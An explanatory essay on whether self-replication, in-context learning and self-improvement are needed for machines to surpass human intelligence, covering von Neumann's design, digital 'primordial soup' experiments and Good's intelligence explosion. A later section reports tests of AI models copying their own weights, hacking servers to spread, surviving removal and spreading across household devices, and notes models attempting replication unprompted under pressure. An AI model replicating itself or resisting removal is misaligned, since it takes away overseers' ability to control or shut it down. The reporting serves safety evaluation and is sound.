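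Language models already do something similar. A part of the network called attention calculates how strongly each earlier word fragment should affect the current one. These strengths depend on the text, so the model uses different information for "bank" after "river" than after "loan". The model also stores intermediate results from the text so far and uses them for every later word. The network learned to make these quick adjustments slowly, during training, as Nikolić's theory requires. It can also get feedback from the environment, such as an error message in the context that changes what an agent does next.

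By this description, in-context learning is a good candidate for the third level, but Nikolić counts only two levels in current AI. He could reply that context changes the network's activity but not its structure. But in software, if a gate that redirects information for a second counts as rewiring, it is hard to say why a stored result that does so for a whole session should count as activity.

In-context learning may still be too shallow to replace learning in the weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues this in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines training a language model on text with no linear algebra in it, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult questions that go beyond the books. You can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and a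 model has a limited number of layers in which to work through such steps before it has to produce the next word fragment. A human student would spend weeks on the books, and her brain would change as she studied.

Another participant replies that the model can write down what it has worked out and start its later steps from that explanation, so the number of layers no longer limits the whole chain of reasoning. Byrnes answers that the explanation is just more textbook, which the model again has to understand from scratch. His answer seems stronger than the reply only for ideas that the model can't express in terms it already knows. Byrnes also relied on reports that models had not produced new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. He wrote in March 2026, before that autumn's theorems, and it isn't yet clear how many new concepts those proofs contain.

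Nobody has run his experiment. The closest attempt used talkie, the model whose training data stops at 1930. It learned to write only very simple Python programs from examples in its context. But talkie is far weaker than current models, so its difficulties may have had little to do with the limits of in-context learning.

Lampinen suggests that the real gap may lie between the levels. Synapses change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, while a language model has a context that lasts for one session and weights that its developers change only in separate training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes connecting the context and the weights by having models consolidate new memories, as brains do partly during sleep. Developers can already put new knowledge into the weights more simply, by training a model to respond without a document as it would with the document in its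 context. But someone still has to run another round of training.

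## Self-replication: von Neumann's argument and the argument from life

A self-replicating system makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. The other two conditions, minimal code and learning from experience, concern how a single system comes to know things. If self-replication were necessary, no machine could exceed human intelligence unless it copied itself or, in a weaker version of the condition, came from a line of machines that did.

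When a company installs a language model on a thousand more computers, the company's staff and software do the copying, so the model has not replicated itself, though researchers have tested whether AI models can. Farmers similarly do the copying when they propagate seedless bananas from offshoots. Self-repair isn't replication either, because a lizard that regrows its tail is still one lizard. Replication also differs from autopoiesis, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a system's continual production of its own parts. Your body replaces its proteins without producing a second body. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that Maturana and Varela did not consider reproduction necessary for autopoiesis.

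*The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that replication always depends on an environment, and that a replicator can be simpler if its environment provides more of what replication requires. For example, a virus can be tiny because it uses a cell's machinery. The difference between replicating and being copied is therefore partly a matter of degree.

At one extreme, the environment does all the copying. If each lamp in a grid switches on when the lamp next to it is on, a single lit lamp soon fills the grid with lit lamps, but it would be odd to credit the lamp with this. McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* recounts several attempts to exclude such cases. Arthur Burks proposed in 1970 that a genuine self-replicator must also work as a general computer, but Gabor Herman then described cells that met this requirement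 and still multiplied as trivially as a crystal grows. Christopher Langton suggested that a replicator must copy and decode a description of itself in separate steps. His own example, a small loop, does this but seems trivial too.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already proposed a different test in 1949, which requires a self-replicator to be able to pass on changes to its descendants. This test is the most relevant to intelligence because a line of perfect copies never becomes more intelligent.

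### Von Neumann's design

According to *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the same history, von Neumann wanted machines complex enough to solve difficult scientific and engineering problems. He was interested in self-reproduction and evolution as ways to get them.

The obvious way to make a machine copy itself is to give it a complete plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann's design avoids this problem. His machine floats among a large supply of simple parts and consists of:

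- a constructor, A, which can build any machine from a description of it;
- a copier, B, which can duplicate any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on and off in the right order;
- a description of A, B and C, stored on a chain of parts much like a punched tape.

The machine then reproduces as follows:

1. C has B duplicate the description until there are three.
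2. C has A build a new A, B and C from one description, which A uses up in the process.
3. C attaches one of the remaining descriptions to the new machine and releases it. The original machine keeps the other.

There are now two complete machines. The description never has to describe itself, because A reads it as instructions while B copies it like any other chain of parts. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy before they divide.

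The description can also cover an extra device, D, that has nothing to do with reproduction. Suppose D is a calculator that can add. Every offspring then gets a calculator too. What happens after a random change depends on where it occurs:

| Where the change occurs | Usual effect on the offspring | Do later generations inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| In A, B or C itself | The machine fails to reproduce properly | No |
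| In the calculator itself | None | No |
| In the description of A, B or C | The offspring cannot reproduce | No |
| In the description of the calculator | The offspring has a different calculator | Yes |

A random change to the description could produce offspring whose calculator multiplies as well as adds. The parent would still only add, but all later generations would inherit the change, because B copies the altered description as accurately as it copied the original. Most random changes would break the calculator.

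### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann began with two observations that seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of that machine and the equipment to follow it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things have had descendants far more complicated than themselves.

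Von Neumann concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only machines simpler than themselves, while a machine above that minimum can make others as complex as itself or more so. Those machines can do the same, so the process may become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he had no good estimate. His later design, which used squares on a grid instead of floating parts, needed about 200,000 squares for one machine and its tape.

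The design explains why such a threshold is plausible. A machine that can only stamp out screws will never make another screw machine. But a general constructor can build something more complicated by following a longer description, without becoming more complicated itself, just as a printer needs no extra parts to print a longer book.

Von Neumann recognized that the threshold depends on what counts as a part and on how much of the replication the environment carries out. Even a lamp can replicate if its environment does enough of the work.

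### What the design proves

The design proves that a machine can in principle build another as complex as itself, and that its descendants can inherit changes. McMullin, an artificial-life researcher at Dublin City University, argues that von Neumann's real problem was how machines can keep making more complex machines, with no fixed limit. On McMullin's reading, a solution requires a family of machines, ranging from simple to complex, in which changes to the descriptions can lead from any machine to any other. Machines that share A, B and C but have different extra devices form such a family.

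McMullin adds "for good measure" that each machine should also be able to copy itself, because Darwinian selection needs this. So even here, the growth of complexity is separate from self-replication. A machine could build a slightly more complex one, which builds a more complex one again, and so on, without any of them ever copying itself. The example leaves open whether machines that design their successors could do this in practice.

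Evolution also won't necessarily follow a path from simple machines to complex ones just because one exists. McMullin calls self-reproduction necessary but not sufficient for Darwinian selection, and nothing in von Neumann's design implies that more complex machines would leave more offspring. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design also leaves out energy and has no way to repair damage.

Von Neumann admitted that his notion of complexity was vague. He meant roughly how difficult a machine's tasks are, rather than how many parts it has. If we use Kolmogorov complexity instead, any large increase has to come from outside information or from chance, such as random changes to the description. The same limit applies to a brain that grows from a genome.

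Von Neumann's threshold concerns what a machine can build, but a machine can be intelligent without building anything. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human Go players without having a constructor.

### The argument from life

Von Neumann's design shows that replicating machines could evolve, but not that intelligent machines have to. The case for necessity comes from the history of life:

1. The only process known to have produced human intelligence from unintelligent beginnings is evolution by natural selection.
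2. Natural selection needs replication, variation (the copies differ) and selection (some differences lead to more copies).
3. A machine that exceeds human intelligence must therefore come from a process with the same three ingredients.

Like the argument from the genome, this argument infers a general requirement from one observed case. It also leaves unclear what has to replicate. An individual's intelligence doesn't depend on whether that individual replicates. People who cannot have children are no less intelligent, and most worker honeybees never breed but still navigate well over long distances.

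The condition can apply only to lineages, so an intelligent individual must have ancestors that replicated but need not replicate itself. This requires much less of a machine. Developers could let programs evolve for as long as necessary and then disable copying in the final version, which would remain just as capable.

The ancestors don't have to copy *themselves* either, because selection needs copies but it doesn't matter what makes them. In a genetic algorithm, the surrounding software usually copies the better candidates and deletes the rest. The argument from life therefore supports replication at most, not self-replication. Kraikivski, whose list of conditions includes replication, restricts his claim to systems that grow without human help.

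Living things need replication to evolve for two reasons that don't apply to software. Organisms die, so any useful change would die with them if they left no offspring. And natural selection can favor one variant over another only if both exist as separate organisms. A file, however, can last indefinitely, and training can improve a single network step by step. Language models acquire most of their knowledge this way, without a population of competing models. *The Next Evolution* adds that a machine could pass everything it had learned directly to its offspring, which no animal can do through its genes.

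A recent argument from biology doesn't depend on replication at all. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe life as having a scalable recipe for intelligence, which they define as flexible problem solving. They draw five design principles from it:

- parts that act independently at several scales;
- growth by self-assembly from active components;
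- constant rebuilding of abilities;
- use of the body's physical constraints;
- signalling throughout the system.

Replication is not among the principles that Pezzulo and Levin recommend to engineers. In one of their best examples, researchers moved a tadpole's eyes to its tail. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpole could still learn from what it saw, without a new round of mutation and selection. Evolution produced tadpoles in the first place, but the example shows how much a single organism can adapt without reproducing. Pezzulo and Levin recommend their principles as useful, and do not claim that intelligence is impossible without them.

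### When replication leads nowhere

Replication with inherited changes does not reliably lead to intelligence. Nils Aall Barricelli discovered this in simulations he worked out by hand on graph paper, before he ran the first computer experiments on evolution in 1953. *From Idea to Reality* describes his simplest world as a row of squares, some containing numbers. At each step, a number such as 3 copied itself three squares to the right, and −3 copied itself three squares to the left. If two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation.

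The numbers multiplied, mutated and adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli complained that they "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another nearby. The numbers formed groups that reproduced together, exchanged members and repaired damage. Barricelli studied these groups on a computer that von Neumann's team had built. In later experiments, he had them compete at a simple board game, using each group's numbers as its strategy. The players gradually improved in some runs but not in others, and in at least one run a parasite stopped the improvement.

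More recent simulations also suggest that selection has no built-in direction. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) studied artificial creatures with neural networks in a simulated ecosystem. Selection consistently influenced the complexity of their neural activity, but did not always increase it. A simple brain may be good enough and need fewer resources. Anyone who wanted to evolve a superhuman machine would therefore have to create conditions that favour intelligence, which is harder than getting programs to replicate.

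### Replicators from random programs

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Computational Life* that self-replicating programs can arise without anyone designing them. They started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In their main programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers along the memory, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a program can overwrite itself and whatever is next to it.

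In each round, the software paired the programs at random and did the following with each pair:

1. It joined the two programs end to end.
2. It ran them as a single program for a limited number of steps.
3. It cut the result in half and returned both halves to the soup.

There was no task or reward, and the software itself never copied a program. At first, most pairs changed only slightly. But once a program happened to copy itself over its neighbour, there were two such programs, and their numbers could grow quickly. Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. One replicator copied itself backwards, which worked because its code was the same in both directions.

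Replicators also appeared in variants of the programming language Forth and in the instruction sets of two real processors. They never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest hand-written replicators in languages like SUBLEQ are much longer, so one is much less likely to arise by chance. The ease of replication again depends on the environment, here the programming language.

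Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a later study from the same Google team, cast doubt on this. The team had developed a test that recognizes a replicator directly, so they no longer had to wait for it to take over. They used it to compare the soup with simply generating random programs:

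| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, with the byte frequencies that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random programs, about half of whose bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte made common | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times faster than blind guessing, but far slower than guessing with well-chosen byte frequencies. The second comparison is a little unfair to the soup, because people chose those frequencies by thinking about what a replicator needs. Even so, Knierim and colleagues conclude that letting programs interact is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators, though it does let them spread.

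They also tested whether replicators must be built from smaller pieces that earlier programs had already combined. When they cancelled interactions that took this combining past a set limit, replicators still appeared but could no longer take over. The first replicator therefore seems to be mostly a lucky arrangement of a few instructions.

The 2024 experiments showed that replication can begin without a designer, which von Neumann's theory had left open. The programs competed for space and some became more complicated, but nobody tested whether they could do anything other than copy themselves, so the experiments did not show any growth in intelligence. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fixed interpreter runs all the programs, so they cannot change the language they are written in. In von Neumann's design, however, the constructor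 that reads the description also evolves.

### Replicators that calculate

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave such programs the task of computing a polynomial, a formula such as x² + 3x. They used 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, written in the instruction set of the Z80, a simple processor with no multiplication instruction. They divided the programs among 32 separate grids and assigned each grid a polynomial. The software gave each program an input and checked its answer. A program that passed three checks was much more likely to be allowed to interact with another, but it still had to copy itself.

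Replication and calculation evolved together. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes and left the rest for calculation, so the number of solved tasks rose. The tasks sped up this change because compact replicators had room for code that gave them more chances to interact.

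Programs solved the hardest polynomials only when there was contact between the grids. In 5% of interactions, a program's partner came from the whole population, so code that had evolved for an easy task could spread to a grid with a harder one. When all 524,288 programs worked on a single task instead, they solved it only if it was among the 15 easiest. Rewarding partly correct answers made no significant difference.

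Cicala and colleagues also ran the most direct test of what *self*-replication contributes. They replaced it with built-in copying, in which the software overwrote one program with an exact copy of the other. This version solved more of the harder tasks, because the programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and every copy was accurate. Self-replication produced more varied evolutionary routes to the same solutions, but not more solutions.

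Evolution did better when the programs did not have to replicate themselves, which is some evidence against self-replication being a necessary condition. But these are tiny programs that calculate polynomials for inputs from 0 to 15, so the result may not extend to anything like human intelligence.

### Jaeger's argument about goals

Another argument from biology concerns autopoiesis, in which each part of a system helps produce others and depends on them, rather than reproduction. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only living things have goals of their own, and uses a cell as an example. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which make up its membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, and so maintains the conditions that the proteins need to fold into working shapes.

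The argument has three steps:

1. General intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals.
2. Only a system that continually produces itself has goals of its own, the most basic of which is to stay alive.
3. Algorithms do not produce themselves, and their goals always come from people.

Jaeger concludes that general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from algorithms, calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth", and expects any artificial general intelligence to come from a biological laboratory. He accepts that software can simulate self-production, as von Neumann's grid did, but thinks a simulated organism would lack the close connection between code and matter found in a real one. He also accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, so his claim is only about exceeding human intelligence in the broad sense.

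His argument avoids the objection about people without children, since they produce their own cells all their lives. But for the same reason, it supports a different condition from self-replication.

The first step partly settles the question by definition, much as Chollet's measure does for learning. If we judge intelligence by performance, the origin of a goal is not important in itself. Having a supervisor choose her problem doesn't make a mathematician's theorems worse. Choosing good problems is also a skill, and a machine would have to be better at it than people to exceed them in virtually every domain. But Jaeger doesn't show that this skill depends on making one's own cells. Bacteria and physicists both stay alive, so staying alive explains little about why physicists can choose good problems and bacteria can't.

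A stronger part of his case is that real problems rarely come with a clear definition. He says algorithms cannot handle ambiguity, common sense, new ways of representing knowledge or goal-setting. This looked more plausible in 2023. Coding agents now often turn a vague request, such as making a website faster, into a series of definite problems and solve them, though like people they sometimes misunderstand what the user wanted.

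### A robot that replaces its own parts

Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot makes it easier to see what Jaeger's condition would require. It runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold it together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. It has three processors, so that two can keep it running while it replaces the third. It also repairs cracks in its plastic shell and rejects fake parts that would damage it.

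Schwitzgebel considers this robot minimally autopoietic and sees no obstacle in principle to building it with ordinary AI and engineering. One could object that it buys its parts instead of making them, but he replies that people can't make all their own vitamins and amino acids either. He is writing about whether AI could be conscious and makes no claim about intelligence.

If the robot counts as autopoietic, engineers could meet Jaeger's condition without a biological laboratory. But meeting it would hardly make a machine more intelligent. For example, a language model running on this robot would not get better at mathematics just because the robot could replace its own leg.

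Jaeger would probably say that the robot does not count, since its parts do not produce each other and people programmed its goal of staying charged. That would fit his definition, but he would then need to explain why a machine would think better if it manufactured its own processors, and his argument about goals doesn't explain this.

### How much information replication takes

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle compare how much information replication and intelligence require. The simplest self-replicating programs they list take 16 to 808 bits. For intelligence, they start with a very low estimate of a million bits, which the astronomer Carl Sagan attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, though Minsky did not remember making exactly that claim. Even by that estimate, intelligence takes about 1,200 to 62,500 times as much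 information as replication. If the brain stores one bit per synapse, it holds 10^13 to 10^15 bits, and the ratio is far larger.

The larger gap is misleading because it compares the instructions for making a replicator with everything stored in an adult brain. Freitas and Merkle also estimate that the human genome would shrink to less than 10^8 bits without its repetitive and non-coding parts. That is enough to specify an organism that reproduces and grows a brain that can learn. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has one of the smallest genomes of any free-growing organism, at about 580,000 base pairs, or 1.2 million bits. If we compare only starting instructions, a human needs less than a hundred times as much information as the bacterium.

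Replication still seems easier to achieve than intelligence. Freitas and Merkle note that the first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, while human-level intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion years. Most of what makes a system intelligent must therefore be something other than its ability to replicate. Replication could still be necessary for intelligence, since even a small part of a system can be essential.

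They also predicted that people would probably build general-purpose physical replicators long before AI. So far the reverse has happened. *The Next Evolution* notes that nobody has yet built the large self-reproducing machines that early writers imagined, but AI systems already outperform people at Go and in parts of research mathematics. Machines evidently did not need to be able to build their own hardware to achieve these results. Copying software is far easier, because a program needs only access to its own files and another computer to run them on.

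## Whether current AI systems can replicate themselves

To replicate itself, a language model has to copy its weights, the software that runs the network and the agent program that carries out its instructions, then get them working on another machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) also required that the copy not depend on the original, so they tested only models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that uses a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, could copy its agent program, but the copy would still send every request to OpenAI's servers and would stop working if the company switched the model off.

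Copying counts as self-replication if the model does it, even if someone else told it to. In most of the tests described here, researchers told the model to replicate. The evidence is mixed on whether models would try it unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that over half of the models tested attempted replication when they were under pressure in their assigned work.

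### What replication in the world would take

A company already has the weights and hardware it needs to copy its model, but a model acting alone would have to get everything itself. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, divides the job into four parts:

- obtaining the weights, which companies guard if the model is closed;
- obtaining computing power, which usually means getting money and passing a cloud provider's identity checks;
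- installing the copy and starting it;
- keeping the copy running when people try to remove it.

Tests usually make self-replication much easier than it would be outside them. Researchers may leave the weights where the model can read them, supply a second machine, or tell the model where to find one. Usually nobody tries to stop the model from copying itself, and a test often ends as soon as the copy answers a message.

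### The Fudan studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete replications by language models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They told two models to replicate themselves and let them work without help. In March 2025 they extended the test to 32 models.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
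| Models | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | 32 models with 1.7 to 123 billion weights |
| Where the copy had to run | On the same device | In a separate container on the same physical server |
| Trials per model | 10 | 10 |
| Result | Llama succeeded 5 times and Qwen 9 times | 11 models succeeded at least once, the best of them 7 times |

A container is a closed-off software environment that works much like a separate computer. In the second study, the researchers supplied the login details needed to request one. They also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the models had to identify what was missing. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

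In three of its first ten trials, Llama never found a way to replicate itself. Sometimes it started a dummy program in place of the copy's neural network and proceeded as if the program were the network. In another failed trial, a model identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own server, which stopped the model and ended the attempt.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Pan and colleagues, the two companies had tested o1, o3-mini and Gemini 1.0 on separate parts of the task and reported that the models managed only a few of them. The Fudan team thinks the companies failed to bring out their models' full abilities, and its own agent program made the model plan three steps ahead. The tasks also differed. The companies asked their models to install a different, smaller model, which falls short of self-replication, but some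 of their tasks involved a real cloud provider or a Bitcoin wallet, which are closer to what a model would face in the world.

The main weakness of the Fudan studies is that the models already had access to the target machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaining that access as the problem earlier replication tests had left unsolved. The models also started in a folder that held their weights and the scripts for running them. Their task was roughly that of a technician installing poorly documented software. Completing it was impressive for 2024 models, but "surpassed the self-replicating red line" seems too strong a description of making a second copy on the same device.

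### RepliBench and its trend

RepliBench covers more of the abilities that replication would require, but tests them as separate tasks. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when given ten attempts at each task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

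This progress is rapid, but to replicate itself a model must succeed at every task in the same attempt. If it had a 60% chance at each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI found that models were best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and struggled with installing the copy and keeping it running. A real attempt would also have to go unnoticed, and AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment.

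Models also struggled with persistence in *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a test that counts a copy as successful only if it can persist and the model can replicate in different computing environments. The models often lost track of what they had been doing and had difficulty making decisions when several agents were involved.

### The tests of 2026

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested whether a model could break into a machine and replicate onto it. The model had to get into a practice server that the researchers had made vulnerable, transfer the weights and get a copy to answer requests. Many runs ended early because the model refused the task, and the published success rates exclude those runs.

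| Model | Whose weights it copied | Success rate without refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 16 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 12 of 82 |

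Only the two Qwen models in the table copied themselves, and neither had the highest rate. Claude and GPT cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. Their scores measure how well they do the work that replication involves.

A copy could also make further copies. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for a second copy made by the first, and 6% for a third made by the second. This decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse, because the targets differed and the copies had the same weights. Multiplying the three rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the third copy, but the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain across four machines on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction.

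Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the model which machine to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the test would probably be finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says a company would probably notice 100 gigabytes moving through its network for every new copy.

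In October, Anthropic examined whether a smaller model could spread across cheap household devices instead of relying on powerful servers. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that models with under 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. In a simplified network of eight simulated devices, a much larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

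Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 was therefore not copying itself. The models that could complete the sequence were too big for the devices, and no smaller model completed it without GLM-5.2's help.

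Anthropic's researchers say in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their rough estimate is that small models could be capable enough by the end of 2026. Outside experts disagree about how much the tests showed. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech expects self-replicating models eventually, but calls the framing of these experiments "somewhat of a misnomer". Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, would have guessed the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

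Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less prominence in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards and later as a checkpoint, then removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released. These changes concern what the companies choose to guard against, so they are not evidence that models cannot replicate.

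### Whether replication has made any model more able

The tests show that replication is not sufficient for exceeding human intelligence. Qwen2.5-14B made working copies of itself in 2025 but was far below human level at most tasks, and the copies were no better because they had the same weights.

Among the Fudan models, those with higher scores on LiveBench, a general test of language models, replicated more often, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. This is probably because general ability makes replication easier. The models got their abilities from training, before the replication test began, and none raised its score by replicating.

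More copies of a model can get more done, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did. But a company can start as many instances as its hardware allows, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Navier–Stokes agents copied their own weights. Even in the Palisade tests, the Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent so that the first would not run out of context, and they gained this benefit before any weights reached the new machine.

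Spreading to new machines could give a model more computing power, but perhaps not much. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz) reports Anthropic's estimate that a network of hijacked devices, as large as one criminals had built, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. The network's combined computing power would be at most that of 40 Nvidia H100 chips, the number in five ordinary AI servers. When Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes, they produced 0.39 tokens a second.

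The closest thing to a gain from replication also comes from Anthropic's study. A nine-billion-weight model practised getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware, and each generation left notes for the next. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, while volny.centrum.cz gives a range of 61% to 84% for the improved rate. This substantial improvement came from the notes, so a single model that kept its own notes between attempts could presumably have improved in the same way, as other agents with fixed weights do.

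### Copies that differ from the original

Natural selection cannot act on exact copies, so Hintze (2026) tested in *Self-Replicating Language Models* whether language models could reproduce with inherited changes. The first models were tiny, and each had learned to output a short program. Running the program trained a new model to output the same program, and mistakes in the output served as mutations.

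In a population of 100 of these replicators, selection raised the share of offspring that were exact copies from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations, but the models got better only at copying. In another experiment, the program also carried a table of instructions for a simple game, in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The table reached a perfect score after 107 rounds of selection. However, Hintze found that scores improved just as fast when ordinary software, rather than a language model, copied and changed the table. As with the programs that evolved to calculate polynomials, the improvement came from selection, not self-replication.

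Hintze also let models copy their weights with small random changes. Their average score on the game rose from 50% to no more than 60%, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve populations survived by evolving a change that switched off mutation. Their copies were then perfect, so they could no longer evolve.

A larger model can reproduce by teaching another network, but the copy is less capable. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a real but very small language model, generate two billion tokens (word fragments) and train a new network on them. The new network learned to output the replication program almost perfectly. But after roughly two days of computing on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, its advantage over guessing on general tests was only about a third of its parent's.

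## Whether designing better successors can replace self-replication

A line of machines improves only if later ones differ from earlier ones. In living things, many of these differences start as copying errors. A machine that was good enough at engineering could instead design a better machine. That would be self-improvement, and it wouldn't require the machine to copy itself.

### Good's argument

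The best-known version of this idea is from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

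Good's argument doesn't involve copying, and the second machine need not share any code with the first. The argument also starts with a machine that already surpasses people, which people would have to build. Good thought we would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

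1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each premise has an exception for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers uses "soon" loosely to mean within decades.

The second premise is about exceeding human intelligence. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If they made the AI by machine learning, for example, they could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

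Chalmers gives two examples of methods that are not obviously extendible. One is biological reproduction, because getting better at reproducing wouldn't make our children geniuses. The other is brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is not more intelligent. Both methods produce more minds of the kind that already exists. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible, and that people could modify an emulated brain, but in both cases the improvement would come from the redesign.

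People can design better successors themselves. The engineers who built AlphaGo, for instance, had no superhuman Go program to help them. A company with a human-level system could likewise train a better one without the first system's help. So exceeding human intelligence doesn't strictly require self-improvement either.

Self-improvement matters more for the third premise, which needs many steps. Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

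Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts they would set in so early. He suggests that Turing's design ability was not enormously greater than the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This argument is somewhat weak, because Turing also had a mathematical education and colleagues. Chalmers thinks it more likely that people or machines would choose not to build the next generation.

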